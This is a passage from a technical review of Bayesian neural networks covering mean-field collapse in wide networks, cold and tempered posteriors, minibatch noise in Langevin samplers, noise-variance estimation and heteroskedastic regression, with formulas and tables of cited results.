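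Their argument is easiest to follow for one hidden layer of M units, where unit k has input weights uₖ and output weight vₖ:

f(x) = (1/√M) Σₖ vₖ φ(uₖ·x)

All the weights have N(0, 1) priors. Mean-field inference makes uₖ and vₖ independent, so the average output is

average of f(x) = (1/√M) Σₖ (average of vₖ) × (average of φ(uₖ·x))

Suppose the activation φ is odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), as tanh is. If uₖ has mean zero, the average of φ(uₖ·x) is zero. The network can therefore produce a nonzero average only by moving the means of both layers away from zero. The KL term in the ELBO penalises each weight by half its squared mean. Combining these facts gives a bound of the form

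|average of f(x)| ≤ (constant that depends on x) × KL / √M

The KL term is also bounded, because the best mean-field Gaussian must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL term therefore cannot exceed its improvement in average log likelihood over the prior. With Gaussian noise, the log likelihood has a maximum, and the prior's average log likelihood converges to a finite value as the width M grows, so the same bound holds for every width and the average output shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. The predictive variance also approaches the prior's. The improvement in fit then goes to zero, and the KL term does too.

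The exact posterior of a wide network depends on the data. Its average output can be nonzero even when every weight has zero mean, because uₖ and vₖ can be correlated. A slight correlation in each of M units adds up to a substantial effect, and mean-field inference rules out these correlations.

Coker and colleagues trained single-layer networks on two observations with targets −1 and +1. For networks wider than about 1,000 units, the average output was within about 0.01 of the prior's. On two small UCI data sets, concrete strength and concrete slump, the test error of tanh networks rose with width.

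The theorem's bounds are too loose to be useful for networks of ordinary width, and the required width grows with both the depth and the number of observations. The theorem also requires an odd activation function, which excludes the common ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones). The paper constructs a data set that a wide ReLU network still fits, but in its experiments wider ReLU networks fitted worse on every data set.

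Mean-field classifiers can also work well at large widths. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the usual width, with a prior variance of 0.01 and a non-odd activation function. At the largest width, averaging over sampled networks gave nearly the same accuracy as the single network with the posterior mean weights, so the posteriors had not reverted to the prior.

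They also found that the best standard deviations for the weights depend on the size of the mean weights. When they averaged the parameters of two separately trained posteriors, the layers' mean outputs became much weaker relative to their inputs, and the same weight noise removed most of the accuracy. At the largest width, halving the standard deviations largely restored it. In linear regression, T = 0.25 would also halve the standard deviations, but cooling a network during training moves the means as well.

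### Giving the data more weight

If the KL term is too strong in a large model, one remedy is to strengthen the likelihood. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026) multiply the log likelihood in the ELBO by D/N, the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples. This is likelihood tempering at T = N/D, so a million parameters and 1,000 examples give T = 0.001.

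They derive the factor from a regression model with D fixed random features and N(0, 1) priors on the weights. Their approximate posterior is even simpler than the usual mean-field one, because all the weights share a single variance. If K is the sum of the squared feature values over all the training data, the best shared variance under the ordinary ELBO is

D / (K/σ² + D)

K stays roughly constant as features are added, since each feature is scaled down to compensate. The variance therefore approaches the prior's value of 1 as D grows. Multiplying the likelihood by D/N replaces K/σ² with (D/N) × K/σ², and D cancels. If the squared features of each example sum to 1, so that K = N, the variance becomes

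1 / (1/σ² + 1)

In the example with 1,024 weights, 25 observations and σ = 0.5, this rule gives T = 0.024 and a variance of 0.2 in every direction, compared with 0.911 without tempering. The factor D/N keeps the variance from reverting to the prior, but 0.2 is 20 times the exact variance along the diagonal and a fifth of the exact variance at right angles to it.

The practical gain can still be large. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a pretrained 50-layer network with more than a million weights reached 28.6% accuracy under the ordinary ELBO and 87.3% with the reweighted one. The method is mainly meant to learn the prior variances during training, whereas tuning them normally requires a separate run for each candidate value. For one network and data set, this cut the tuning time from 88.5 hours to 2.2.

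These results are stronger evidence about the means than about the uncertainty. Harvey and colleagues report that using only the mean weights gave about the same accuracy as averaging over 10 samples. In a small regression test, their predictions matched the exact posterior well near the data, but their intervals were too narrow far from it. Their image experiments also used random crops and flips, which alone can favour a lower temperature.

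### Temperature schedules for wide networks

Zhang and Randrianarisoa determine whether a temperature that falls with the width of the network can recover the exact predictions. They study the simplest network that loses its mean, which has one hidden layer of M units and no activation function. They set T = τ/M^c, with positive constants τ and c, and let M grow while the data stay fixed. The training inputs have d uncorrelated coordinates, each with an average square of 1.

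The mean and the variance respond to temperature at different rates. Suppose the network's average output is w·x for some vector w. Moving the weight means far enough to produce w raises the T-weighted KL term by at least T√(dM) × |w|. Fitting the data better can lower the loss by at most a fixed multiple of |w|, so the mean can be nonzero only when T is at most of order 1/√M. At the optimum, at most one hidden unit contributes to the mean.

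All M units contribute to the variance. For each unit, the strength of the data relative to the prior is proportional to 1/(MT), so the units keep their prior variances until T falls to the order of 1/M. By then the mean has passed the exact posterior mean and reached the least-squares fit, which ignores the prior.

The table gives the limits for their simulated data set, which had 40 observations, two input coordinates and a noise variance of 20. The predictions are for one test input and leave out the observation noise.

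| Schedule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, T = 1 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| c below 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 (the prior's) |
| c = 1/2, best τ for the mean | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | 2.05 | 0.5 |
| c = 1, best τ for the variance | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| c above 1 | 2.05 | 0 |

No schedule of this form gives both the right mean and variance. The rule of Harvey and colleagues corresponds to c = 1 with τ = 40/3, because this network has 3M parameters. Its limiting mean is 2.05, twice the exact value. Its limiting variance, from the formula in Zhang and Randrianarisoa, is 0.41, which is closer to the prior variance than to the exact variance.

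This conflict matters most when the data are weak. The exact mean here is half the least-squares value because the data and the prior are equally strong. With 100 times as many observations, the exact mean would be about 99% of the least-squares value, and a schedule with c = 1 would get both quantities nearly right.

The proof covers only linear networks, and it describes the best possible mean-field solution, which training may not find. Networks may also need to be extremely wide before they get close to the limits. With c = 0.95, the simulated variance was 0.29 at a width of about 1,000, then rose back towards 0.5 but reached only 0.356 at a width of 268 million. Nobody has yet worked out the corresponding limits for cooling the whole posterior.

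### Comparing seven methods

If cooling partly corrects for errors in the inference method, its benefit should vary between methods that target the same posterior. Cheng and colleagues tested this on image classifiers without data augmentation, using small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. For each data set, they combined seven inference methods with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and lowered the temperature of the whole posterior from 1 to 10⁻⁷, with three random seeds per combination.

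| Method | How it represents the posterior | Effect of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON | Independent Gaussian for each weight | Strong improvement |
| Linearised Laplace | Gaussian around one trained network | Varies with the data set and the score |
| SVGD and WGD | Several networks that repel each other in weight space | Little change |
| Function-space SVGD and WGD | Several networks whose outputs repel each other | Slight improvement |

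The choice of prior family made little difference to these results. The two mean-field methods performed worst even at their best temperatures, so cooling did not make up for their poorer approximation. The groups of interacting networks often matched or beat a single network trained with SGD.

The theory for linear regression explains part of the pattern. The Laplace approximation in this study keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so each weight gets the variance 1/Aⱼⱼ, the same formula as in mean-field inference. It should therefore make the same errors. The interacting networks are probably less sensitive to temperature because cooling the whole posterior does not move its modes. If the repulsion is weak, each network ends up near a mode at any temperature.

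Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed no cooling on unaugmented text data, as the previous section described. This result and Cheng and colleagues' comparison of seven methods suggest that much of the cold posterior effect in mean-field networks comes from the approximation. The comparison does not prove this, because it did not include an exact posterior.

Several design choices also limit the results. The study chose the learning rate and batch size by validation accuracy, which can favour settings with poor uncertainty estimates, and the paper attributes a spike in the Laplace method's NLL to this. It chose them separately at each temperature, so neighbouring points on a curve may come from different training settings. The search was also small. The study fixed the width of each prior in advance, so it provides little evidence about whether a better-scaled prior would have helped.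 It tested no temperature above 1, so it could not detect a benefit from warming, which the linear theory predicts for unfamiliar inputs.

### Minibatch noise as an unintended temperature

A sampler can also miss the target through its own noise. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, solved the problem exactly for one weight with a Gaussian posterior. In the notation used here, the energy is aw²/2 plus a constant, the step size is δ, and the minibatch estimate of the gradient has variance v. With a constant step, the mean of the samples is correct, but their variance is

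(1/a) × (1 + δv/2) / (1 − δa/2)

The factor after 1/a acts as an unintended temperature. Its denominator comes from the finite step, as described in the first section, and its numerator comes from the minibatches.

If the residuals are about σ in size and each step draws b of the n observations, then v is roughly n/b times the data's contribution to a. The minibatch error is therefore about n/b times the step error. *Quantifying the mini-batching error*, a 2021 analysis of Langevin samplers, likewise treats the minibatch error as the dominant one.

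In the one-weight model with 100 observations and σ = 1, a is 21. The table shows the sampler's actual temperature when it is set to T = 1.

| Observations per step | δa = 0.2 | δa = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.97 |

For 50,000 images in batches of 128, n/b is about 390. Keeping the minibatch error below 10% would require δa of about 0.0005 in the steepest direction, and the chain would then need thousands of steps to lose its dependence on its starting point, even in that direction.

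One might lower the temperature setting to compensate, since this reduces the injected noise. The sampler then reaches the correct variance if

T = 1 − δa/2 − δv/2

With 10 observations per step and δa = 0.02, the nominal T that gives the samples the correct spread is 0.895. With δa = 0.2 it is slightly negative, so the samples are too spread out even with no injected noise. Below some nominal T, minibatch noise determines the actual temperature, and a plot of NLL against nominal T goes flat.

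Minibatch noise can hide a wrong noise scale. Suppose σ is 0.1 in the same model, but the real noise has a standard deviation of 1. The exact posterior standard deviation is 0.022, about a tenth of the correct 0.218. The gradients are much noisier than the model implies, because the residuals are ten times larger than σ. With 10 observations per step and δa = 0.2, the sampled standard deviation is 0.237, which is close to the correct value by coincidence. Halving δa changes it to 0.164, which would reveal the problem.

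A single temperature describes these errors only if the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is usually not the case in a network. Minibatch noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the data constrain the weights most, so the sampler's effective temperature is above 1 in those directions and close to 1 in the others. Lowering T to correct the noisier directions then makes the sampled distribution too narrow in the others.

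The same condition applies to ordinary SGD, which some researchers treat as an approximate sampler. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives SGD an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, but only in special cases, such as when the noise is roughly equal in all directions. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, notes that SGD's long-run distribution is a function of the training loss only when the noise is equal in all directions.

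A chain in equilibrium looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards, but uneven noise can make it circulate. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) estimated this circulation in a Langevin sampler at several batch sizes. The circulation fell as batch size grew and became negligible at the largest sizes, where the sampling bias also vanished.

Vollmer and colleagues propose estimating the minibatch variance and injecting correspondingly less noise, which removes the minibatch error to first order in the step size. The sampler of Zambon and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same idea. The correction works only while the minibatch noise is smaller than the noise the sampler needs. In a test with 1,000 observations, it helped at every step size with minibatches of 200, but made the result worse with minibatches of 10 and large steps.

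A smaller step also slows the chain. Vollmer and colleagues show that the best constant step for a run of K steps is proportional to K^(−1/3), so it is ten times smaller for a run 1,000 times longer.

### Samplers that can use minibatch noise

In ordinary Langevin dynamics with momentum, random kicks change the speed of the moving point, and their strength sets the temperature. Microcanonical Langevin sampling keeps the speed constant, so the gradient and the random kicks change only the direction of travel. Stronger kicks randomize the direction faster but do not change the sampled distribution, because the temperature enters only through the gradient. Minibatch noise could therefore replace the injected noise without raising the sampler's temperature.

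Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, prove that this works in the limit of small steps if the noise is equally strong in all directions, and that uneven noise still biases the result. To reduce this bias, they keep running estimates of the noise in each component of the gradient and rescale the weights to make the noise roughly even.

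They tested the samplers on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, adding artificial noise to the gradients. The table shows the bias for a Gaussian that is much wider in some directions than in others. Bias here is the squared error in the average of θ² divided by the variance of θ², where θ is a sampled coordinate. With exact gradients, the microcanonical sampler's bias was 0.0001.

| Gradient noise | Ordinary Langevin | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, rescaled |
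|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Different for each coordinate | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Correlated between coordinates | 0.189 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Varies with position | 0.328 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

Rescaling removes most of the bias, but what remains is still hundreds of times the bias with exact gradients.

On small regression networks, the rescaled minibatch sampler's NLL came close to that of its full-batch version for the same number of passes through the data. For predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, the NLL was −0.67 for the full-batch sampler, −0.63 for the rescaled minibatch sampler and −0.18 for a standard stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum. For predicting the energy use of buildings, the values were −2.20, −2.02 and −1.06.

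On a larger network, with 428,000 weights, the sampler became unstable at every step size Sommer and colleagues tried, with or without rescaling. Their method therefore monitors how much the total energy, which should stay constant, changes at each step. It shrinks the step size when the change is unusually large and cancels the step when the change is extreme. With this safeguard, an ensemble of chains on a CIFAR-10 network with 11 million weights reached an NLL of 0.260, compared with 0.258 for the cyclical Langevin sampler of Zhang and colleagues and 0.303 for an ordinary ensemble of trained networks.

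These scores do not show that the large chains sampled the posterior at T = 1. The rescaling ignores correlations between the noise in different weights and omits a correction that the theory requires when the scale varies with position in weight space. Cancelling steps by a fixed rule alters the distribution, unlike the accept step in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The chains also started from trained networks, so a short run could score well without exploring much of the posterior.

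## Estimating the noise scale from data

The residuals of a fitted network can be used to estimate σ, but a flexible network also fits part of the noise, so its residuals are too small. Estimators of σ differ mainly in how they account for this.

### Training residuals

The simplest estimate is the σ that maximises the likelihood of the fitted network. If RSS is the residual sum of squares, the terms of the negative log likelihood that contain σ are

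(n/2) log σ² + RSS/(2σ²)

For Gaussian noise, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise variance is σ² = RSS/n, where RSS is the residual sum of squares and n is the number of training points. In linear regression with p weights, the expected RSS of the least-squares fit is n − p times the true noise variance, so the estimate is on average 1 − p/n times the true value. If a network passes through every training point, the estimate is zero however noisy the data are.

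David MacKay, who developed much of the early theory of Bayesian neural networks, corrected the divisor in the early 1990s:

σ² = RSS / (n − γ), with γ = Σⱼ hⱼ / (hⱼ + σ²/s²)

Here γ is the effective number of parameters, and hⱼ is the data strength along direction j of weight space. Each direction contributes between 0, if the data don't constrain it, and 1, if they determine it firmly. With n = 100 and RSS = 0.5, accounting for 50 effective parameters raises the estimate of σ² from 0.005 to 0.01, and σ from 0.071 to 0.1. Because γ depends on σ, one has to alternate between the two formulas until the values of γ and σ stop changing.

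The correction becomes sensitive to small errors in γ when the network fits almost every point. With n = 100 and RSS = 0.01, the estimated noise variance is 0.01 if γ is 99 and 0.005 if γ is 98. For a neural network, γ is computed from an approximate curvature matrix, which is rarely accurate enough to distinguish these two values.

### Held-out points and repeated measurements

Residuals on held-out points do not shrink in this way, because the network has not fitted the noise in those points. Their average square estimates σ² plus the squared error of the network's predicted mean, which can be large. In least-squares regression with 100 observations, 50 weights and Gaussian inputs, the held-out squared error averages about twice the true noise variance, while the training error averages half of it.

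The mean squared error on held-out data is the right total variance for a single trained network. It is too large to use as σ² in a Bayesian network, which adds the variance of its sampled functions to σ². Subtracting the function's average posterior variance at the held-out points corrects for this, provided that variance is accurate. The estimate does not need many points. With m points and Gaussian errors, its relative standard error is √(2/m), which is 10% for 200 points, or about 5% in σ.

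Repeated measurements at the same input give an estimate of the noise variance σ² without a network. If two readings at each input differ by d, the estimate is the average of d²/2 over the inputs. For example, readings of 10.1 and 10.3 contribute 0.02 to the average. The estimate excludes any error that both readings share, such as error from a badly calibrated instrument. It can also be too small for the likelihood when the network cannot represent the true function, because the residuals then include the network's own error.

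### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, which is the evidence Z from the first section, averages the likelihood over the prior instead of evaluating it at the best fit. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, use it for a network in which only the M weights of the last layer have a distribution. If m and V are the posterior mean and covariance of those weights,

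log Z = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − RSS/(2σ²) − ‖m‖²/(2s²) − (M/2) log s² + ½ log det V

The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which is wrong when V is the covariance. Maximising log Z over σ² gives exactly MacKay's formula. The correction comes from the determinant, since a smaller σ shrinks V and so reduces the evidence.

This protection covers only the weights in the integral. When training also chooses the hidden layers by maximising log Z, those layers can fit noise without adding to γ. Ober and Rasmussen warn that the noise variance then tends towards zero. One of their remedies is to give σ² an inverse-gamma prior and integrate over it, which makes the prediction a Student-t distribution. Two-layer networks with this change had the best likelihoods on the UCI data and avoided the worst failures on versions of those data with a gap in the training inputs. The variants that did worse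 also sampled σ, but only after training the hidden layers, so it seems to matter that σ is uncertain while the network learns its features.

In variational inference, the value of σ² that maximises the ELBO is the average squared error under the fitted distribution q. Haußmann, Hamprecht and Kandemir (2018), in *Sampling-Free Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks by Variance Backpropagation*, recompute it after every pass through the data. It splits into two parts:

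σ² = RSS/n + average variance of f(xᵢ, w) under q

where RSS now refers to the mean prediction. In linear regression with the exact posterior, the variances at the training inputs add up to γσ². Solving for σ² gives RSS/(n − γ), which is MacKay's estimate again.

A mean-field q has too much variance at the training inputs, as the previous section showed, so this estimate of the noise is too large. In the example with 1,024 weights and 25 observations, the true noise variance is 0.25 and the training error is about 0.24. On the first update, the mean-field variance adds 0.91 to the training error. The larger σ² then gives the data less weight, which widens q further, and the estimate settles at about 1.22, almost five times the true value.

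### Sampling the noise with the weights

A sampler can treat the precision τ = 1/σ² as one more unknown. The usual prior is a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, whose density is proportional to τ^(a−1) exp(−bτ). The Gaussian likelihood contributes τ^(n/2) exp(−τ RSS/2), so for given weights

τ is distributed as Gamma(a + n/2, b + RSS/2)

with mean (a + n/2)/(b + RSS/2). The prior acts like 2a extra observations whose squared residuals add up to 2b.

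Estimating σ is safer when averaging over the weights than when optimising them together with σ. If the network can fit every point, the joint density grows without limit as σ goes to zero, so an optimiser pushes σ towards zero. Averaging avoids this because the weights that fit all n points to within about σ occupy a volume proportional to σⁿ, which cancels the factor σ⁻ⁿ in the likelihood. The probability of a tiny σ then depends on the priors and does not diverge.

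Monemi and colleagues compared a variational posterior over the noise variance with a fixed value. They predicted vitamin production in bacteria from 10 summaries of 4,088 gene measurements, with 56 training samples and 15 test samples, and repeated the split 10 times. They set the fixed variance to the larger of an ordinary network's training error and a fifth of the target variance.

| Inputs | Noise variance | Squared error | Width of 95% intervals | Coverage |
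|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 summaries | Fixed | 1.40 | 2.82 | 80% |
| 10 summaries | Learned | 0.79 | 4.50 | 98% |
| All 4,088 genes | Fixed | 0.36 | 1.34 | 72% |
| All 4,088 genes | Learned | 0.31 | 3.84 | 100% |

Monemi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the heavier tails that come from averaging over the variance. But with 56 observations, an exact treatment of a simple model gives a Student-t distribution whose 95% interval is only about 2% wider than a Gaussian one. Most of the improvement must therefore come from a larger σ, which a better point estimate could also have given. In the last row the learned noise is too large, since Gaussian errors of the size in that row would need intervals only about 2.2 wide.

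### What a temperature does once σ is learned

Tempering a Gaussian likelihood amounts to replacing σ² by Tσ² only while σ is fixed, as an earlier section noted. When the model learns σ, the tempered likelihood contributes τ^(n/2T) exp(−τ RSS/(2T)), so for given weights

τ is distributed as Gamma(a + n/(2T), b + RSS/(2T))

If n is large enough that n/(2T) and RSS/(2T) are much larger than the prior's a and b, the posterior mean of the noise precision is close to n/RSS, whatever the temperature. Tempering the likelihood counts every observation 1/T times. Copying a data set does not change the typical size of its residuals, so the estimate of σ barely changes, but the weights look better determined.

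The table uses the one-weight model with 100 observations, a best-fit RSS of 100 and a Gamma(3, 1) prior on the precision. The last column shows the alternative reading, in which σ is fixed at 1 and the predictions use noise variance Tσ².

| T | Learned σ | Standard deviation of the weight | Predicted spread at x = 1, σ learned | Predicted spread at x = 1, σ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.214 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
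| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.070 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.022 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When σ is learned, a low temperature removes epistemic uncertainty but leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. It can no longer correct a σ that is too large.

An easy mistake in code is to divide only the squared errors by T and leave the term (n/2) log τ at full weight. The learned precision is then about nT/RSS, and its factor of T cancels the 1/T on the squared errors. The weights have almost the same posterior as at T = 1, but the noise variance in the predictions is too large by a factor of 1/T.

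The learned noise does move when the network has many well-determined directions, because the RSS of the sampled networks itself depends on T. If the data fix p directions firmly and the priors are weak, averaging over the weights gives

σ² ≈ RSS / (n − pT)

where RSS belongs to the best fit. At T = 1 this is MacKay's formula, and as T goes to zero it becomes the uncorrected RSS/n. In the example with 100 observations, 50 parameters and an RSS of 0.5, σ² is 0.01 at T = 1, 0.0053 at T = 0.1 and 0.02 at T = 1.5. Cooling therefore undoes the correction for overfitting.

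In a network that can fit every point, tempering with T < 1 also removes the protection against tiny values of σ. The likelihood's factor becomes σ^(−n/T), while the volume of well-fitting weights still shrinks only as σⁿ. Their product grows as σ shrinks, so only the rate b in the prior keeps σ from collapsing.

### Regression runs that learn σ and temper

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, sampled the noise precision under a Gamma(3, 1) prior and also tempered the likelihood. They ran HMC on three UCI data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and drawing 600 samples in total from 8 chains. They multiplied the log likelihood by λ = 1/T and chose λ for each data set by the likelihood of validation data.

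| Data set | λ | T | Prior variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (resistance of hulls) | 6 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Boston (house prices) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Energy (heating of buildings) | 8 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

Setting λ = 6 counts each yacht six times in the likelihood. It does not imply that σ was √6 times too large, because σ was sampled rather than fixed.

The noise prior may explain part of the benefit. Even with an RSS of zero, the mean precision cannot exceed (a + n/2)/b, so the learned σ has a minimum. The yacht data have 308 rows, about 277 of them for training, so with a Gamma(3, 1) prior the minimum is 0.084. Counting the data six times (λ = 6) lowers it to 0.035. If the targets were standardised and their noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, the learned σ would be 0.093 at λ = 1 and 0.053 at λ = 6. For Boston-like data, with 455 rows and a noise level of 0.3, it would be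 0.30 at both values of λ. This fits the pattern in the table, because networks predict the yacht and energy targets much more precisely than house prices.

The paper mentions normalising the features but not the targets, and on unscaled targets the floor would hardly matter. The prior is another possible cause. Sharma and colleagues set the prior variance of the weights so that an ordinary trained network would not overfit, which may have made the prior too tight for sampling. A larger λ would compensate for that too. They report only the tuned runs, so the size of the gain over T = 1 is unknown. To separate these causes, one could lower b, which adds no computation, before trying a temperature.

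### Noise that varies with the input

A single learned σ can do harm when the noise differs between regions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which about half the points sit exactly at the origin with no noise, and the rest have random inputs, a true mean of zero and Gaussian noise. The model uses polynomials of degree up to 50 and one shared noise variance.

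In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, about half the data points have no noise, but the model assumes the same variance for all of them. The best shared variance is half that of the noisy points, so those points count for twice as much as they should. With 100 observations, the ordinary posterior fitted a wiggly curve to their noise, even though the model included the correct flat line and gave it substantial prior probability. A temperature of 2 would exactly restore the proper weight of the noisy points, and an algorithm that chose the temperature from the data picked about 2.5. When the learned noise is wrong in this way, the posterior should be warm, which is the opposite of the usual finding with image classifiers.

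The direct solution is a network that outputs both a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Its loss for one observation is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Minimising this over a large network fails in two ways. The derivative with respect to σ²(x) is

(σ²(x) − (y − μ(x))²) / (2σ⁴(x))

Once the mean passes through a training point, the residual is zero and the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²(x)). This derivative is always positive, so training lowers the variance. It also grows as the variance falls, from 50 at a variance of 0.01 to 5,000 at 0.0001. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the network fits the noise in its training data while predicting a variance close to zero.

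In the other failure, the network assigns a large variance to points it has not yet learned. The gradient for the mean is the residual divided by σ²(x), so a point with σ = 10 contributes a gradient a hundred times smaller than a point with the same residual and σ = 1. The network then models the pattern as noise and stops fitting it.

### Phase diagrams for the two penalties

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped both failures by training many networks with different penalties. They used one network with weights θ for the mean and another with weights φ for the precision, and minimised

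ρ × average loss + (1 − ρ) × [ω‖θ‖² + (1 − ω)‖φ‖²]

Here ρ sets the weight of the data, and ω (γ in the paper) sets the mean network's share of the penalty. Five kinds of solution appeared.

| Penalties | Mean | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both networks | Constant | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the noise | Flat, misses the pattern | Absorbs the pattern as noise |
| Too weak on the mean | Passes through the points | Shrinks to almost nothing |
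| Enough on the mean, too weak on the noise | Does not overfit | Matches each residual exactly |
| A narrow range in between | Follows the pattern | Follows the real changes in noise |

When penalties are weak, the model switches abruptly from one kind of overfitting to the other, as in a phase transition, so a small adjustment can turn a useless constant mean into one that interpolates the data.

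The penalties are equivalent to Gaussian priors, and ρ acts as an inverse temperature. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the weight of the data relative to the penalties ninefold, as tempering the likelihood at T = 1/9 would. Lowering the temperature of a network that learns its noise therefore moves it towards the overfitting regions.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) replaces the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalises their slopes. It proves that the resulting loss has no solution without penalties and is unbounded below if either function is unpenalised. A solution exists when both penalties are positive and the precision has an upper limit. The equations also show that a given penalty smooths more strongly where data are sparse.

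The theorem explains why weight decay on the mean alone is not enough, but it does not locate the good region for a real network. The same analysis reduces the search for that region from two penalty strengths to one. With ten candidate values for each, that takes 10 training runs instead of 100. Repeated runs at the same setting can still differ a lot, because the loss may have several minima.

### Learning the variance after the mean

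Several remedies change the gradients. β-NLL multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β)(x) and treats that factor as a constant when differentiating. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. Faithful training also gives the mean this gradient, and it stops the variance output from influencing the shared layers. Neither method prevents the variance from collapsing once the residuals vanish.

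In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) train the mean alone and then fit the variance on held-out data. For each hidden layer, they fit a variance that is a linear function of the layer's activations, passed through a function that keeps it positive. They then average the Gaussians from all the layers. They compare this with networks trained on the mean and variance jointly, whose variances they rescale by one constant fitted to the same held-out data. The table shows test NLL for predicting the internal energy at absolute zero of small molecules in the QM9 data set.

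| Method | Test NLL |
|---|---|
| Constant variance | −2.85 |
| Joint training, ordinary loss | −2.93 |
| Joint training, β-NLL | −2.86 |
| Faithful training | −2.32 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 |

For a closely related target, 200 held-out points, about 0.2% of the training set, were enough to beat the joint methods. The approach also works on models too large to retrain. Compared with a constant variance, it lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 on UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 on AllScAIP, both models of molecular energies. On California house prices, however, it did worse than β-NLL, with an NLL of 0.52 against 0.43.

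Jordahn and colleagues also found that jointly trained networks often ranked their inputs correctly by noise, even when the predicted variances had shrunk almost to zero. Multiplying the variances by one constant then corrected most of the problem, and without it the scores were extremely poor. The constant is the average of eᵢ²/vᵢ on held-out data, the same rescaling that an earlier section derived for Gaussian processes.

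Their variance covers the whole held-out error, including the part caused by an inaccurate mean. A Bayesian network that used this variance as σ²(x) and then added the spread of its sampled functions would count that part twice.

In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2026) build a Bayesian network on a separately learned variance. They train a network to predict the mean, fit a second network to the squared residuals, and then infer the posterior over the weights with that variance held fixed. If the mean is right, a squared residual is σ²(x) times the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so it has a Gamma distribution with mean σ²(x). The Gamma loss avoids the factor 1/σ⁴ that destabilises joint training of the mean and variance. They then repeat the last two steps with the Bayesian network's mean, and find that one repetition is enough.

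Fixing the noise first made the largest difference for mean-field inference. On the UCI concrete data, the test NLL was 140.6 with joint training and 3.11 with the noise fixed first. With a Langevin sampler the gain was much smaller, from 3.07 to 2.87, and on the yacht data joint training was better, at 1.00 against 1.27. Much of the benefit therefore comes from correcting a failure of the mean-field approximation.

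Likelihood scores cannot show whether a model has separated noise from model uncertainty, so Yi and Bessa also tested on data with known noise. On simulated deformations of materials with 50 training sequences, the Gamma loss reduced the distance between the estimated and true noise from 0.043 with β-NLL to 0.021. On photographs of faces with several labels each, the distance fell from 18.6 with a jointly trained β-NLL network to 13.5, but the 95% intervals had only 55% coverage.

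The procedure still learns its noise from training residuals, which are too small if the first network overfits. Yi and Bessa assume that the error of the mean vanishes as data accumulate, but it may not be negligible with a small data set and a large network. Fitting the variance network to held-out residuals would avoid this problem but leave less data for training. Neither choice constrains the noise estimate much for inputs far from the data. When the test images differed from the training images, the estimated noise rose along with the epistemic uncertainty, although only the epistemic uncertainty should have risen.

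## Choosing the temperature from data

In regression with a fixed σ, choosing T for a tempered likelihood is another way of choosing σ, so the estimators in the previous section apply. In classification, and in regression that learns σ, T is a separate setting, and its best value depends on the score it is chosen to improve.

### Why the tempered likelihood cannot choose T

One might treat T as another unknown and maximise the tempered likelihood over w and T together. This fails because the tempered likelihood is not a probability distribution over the data unless T = 1. Its logarithm is

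(1/T) × log p(data | w)

For any given w, tempering only multiplies the log likelihood by 1/T, so the maximum over T lies at one end of the range. A classifier's log likelihood is negative because its probabilities are below 1, so the maximum is at T = ∞ however well the network fits. In regression the sign of the log likelihood can depend on the units. If the residuals and σ are both 0.1 metres, the average log density is 0.88 and the maximum is at T = 0. In centimetres the average is −3.72 and the maximum is at T = ∞.

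The tempered Gaussian likelihood is not normalised. Dividing it by its normalising constant gives a Gaussian with variance Tσ² and adds a term −½ log T to the log density, which penalises large T. The likelihood is then maximised at T = RSS/(nσ²), the ordinary estimate of the noise variance divided by the assumed one.

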